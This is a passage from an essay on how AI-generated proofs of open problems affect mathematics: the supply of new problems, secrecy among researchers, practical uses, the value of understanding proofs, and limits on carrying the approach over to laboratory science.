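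There are good reasons to doubt that problems will run out soon. AI solutions have already led to further work. Within days of the unit distance result, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems. Four other papers in the October release cite the paper on Riemann's function. Famous proofs can also make older work more valuable. Mathematicians had spent decades proving theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...", and the conclusions of all these theorems became established results in November.

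AI can also turn up questions that nobody thought to ask. In October 2025 a group of mathematicians gave a problem about ways of ordering a set of items to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs. They wanted examples that maximized a certain measure of complexity. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that the answers contained enormous hypercubes, the higher-dimensional equivalents of cubes. Geordie Williamson, one of the group, said this structure had been "in front of our nose" for 50 years.

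But the mathematicians, not AlphaEvolve, noticed the hypercubes and saw why they mattered. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures only problem-solving, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. It may also be harder to teach to an AI, because no program can check whether a question was worth asking.

The number of new problems per solution therefore probably depends on how well people understand the solutions. Bloom, for example, reworked Astra's answer to problem 1 in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. If a team of specialists needed two months to understand each of the 372 October results this well, 30 teams would need about two years to get through them all.

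Tao's argument is more convincing as a warning about the next few years than as a prediction that mathematics will end. He says himself that there are infinitely many problems, of unlimited difficulty, and that the frontier will always expand. Meanwhile, AI can use up the well-known lists of problems much faster than people can write good new ones.

### Keeping ideas secret

Mathematicians may also stop telling one another about good problems. Tao says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. The Navier–Stokes proof has already led to such a dispute. In Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?", Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

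In *Open problems, open mathematics*, the probabilist Auffinger (2026) reports that colleagues have said they will no longer post papers on arXiv. Young researchers are rushing papers out because they fear that others could quickly carry out a strategy they have outlined. Auffinger now tells students to be extra careful about sharing unfinished work. He suspects that mathematicians could safely be open in the past because turning even a full outline into a proof took so much effort.

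These reports come from one mathematician's circle, and nobody has yet measured how much less people share. If the habit of sharing less spreads, more people will unknowingly work on the same problem, and fewer will hear of ideas they could build on. These effects would lower λ and φ, respectively, in the idea production function, so mathematicians could find new ideas more slowly even if good problems were plentiful.

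Biologists faced a similar problem during the Human Genome Project. They agreed on rules, called the Bermuda Principles, for releasing DNA sequences quickly, and later agreed on ways to credit the people who produced the data. Auffinger suggests that mathematicians need something comparable, but doesn't yet know what it should be. A rule that credited people for posing good problems, as well as for solving them, would at least give people a reason to share them.

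### What other people can use

The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a faster method for computing Fourier transforms, which phones and medical scanners do constantly, but for a billion data points it would save less than a trillionth of the work. Another is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof could save people from looking for fast methods that don't exist, but it doesn't give them a better method.

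The Riemann hypothesis has few immediate uses either. It guarantees that certain tests for whether a number is prime always work, but programmers already had fast tests that almost never fail. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding are an exception, because they matter as soon as anyone knows about them.

Aaronson expects that once mathematicians understand the ideas in the 372 results, they will use them to do many new things, some of them practical. The history of number theory gives some support for this, since it had hardly any practical use until the 1970s, when it became the basis of public-key encryption. But plenty of theorems have never had a use outside mathematics.

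Aaronson's forecast depends on people understanding the proofs, and some are very hard to read. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, spent much of her career trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the AI's paper so badly written that she needed AI's help to read it, but she thought mathematicians had a lot to learn from the paper.

David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, argues in his April essay *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) that the main product of mathematics is understanding. In one of his own papers, the theorem he was proudest of was easy to prove, and so was most of what led up to it. The hard part was guessing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He later used one of those definitions to solve a well-known problem, and other researchers used the same language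 in a 700-page book, so an AI that had only proved the theorem would have missed the most useful part of the work.

Bessis also describes how claiming a result can discourage others from explaining it. He once announced a theorem on the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof. He had hoped a younger mathematician would develop it, but his claim had removed the reward for doing so. AI could have the same effect on a much larger scale, because universities and journals give more credit for proving a theorem first than for explaining one that a machine has proved.

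Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, goes further and says that usefulness can't be separated from understanding, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know and so can't simply ask for the right answer. That is often true, but people also use a lot of mathematics they don't understand. Many mathematicians rely on the classification of finite simple groups, though few of them have read its proof, which is thousands of pages long. An engineer can also use a theorem without understanding its proof, as long as the statement is clear. Understanding the proof matters most when someone wants to apply its method to a different problem.

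Aaronson acknowledges that people could eventually leave both the understanding and the applications to AI models. If they did, his view and Bessis's would be less relevant to how fast technology improves, but just as relevant to why people value mathematics.

### What does not carry over to the laboratory

Mathematicians can afford to use an AI that fails 97% of the time, because each attempt costs $300 and Lean identifies the correct proofs. They spend about $10,000 per success. A biologist with the same success rate would need about 33 tests for each discovery, which would cost $3.3 million at $100,000 a test. Some of the apparent discoveries would also be false, so other laboratories would have to repeat the tests, which isn't necessary for a proof that Lean has accepted.

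Other sciences also have few ready-made lists of problems like Erdős's. Much of the research on Alzheimer's disease, for example, consists of turning "What causes it?" into questions that an experiment could settle. AI's success in mathematics therefore gives little idea of how well it would do at that.

On the other hand, laboratory science may be less likely to run short of good problems. Experiments can produce surprises, as Röntgen's did when he discovered X-rays. Such surprises can create work for mathematicians too. Auffinger says that many of the questions he hears from biologists need new mathematics, and that attempts to understand how genes drift through a population have already led to new kinds of random process. If AI speeds up biology, mathematicians may find some of their next good problems there.
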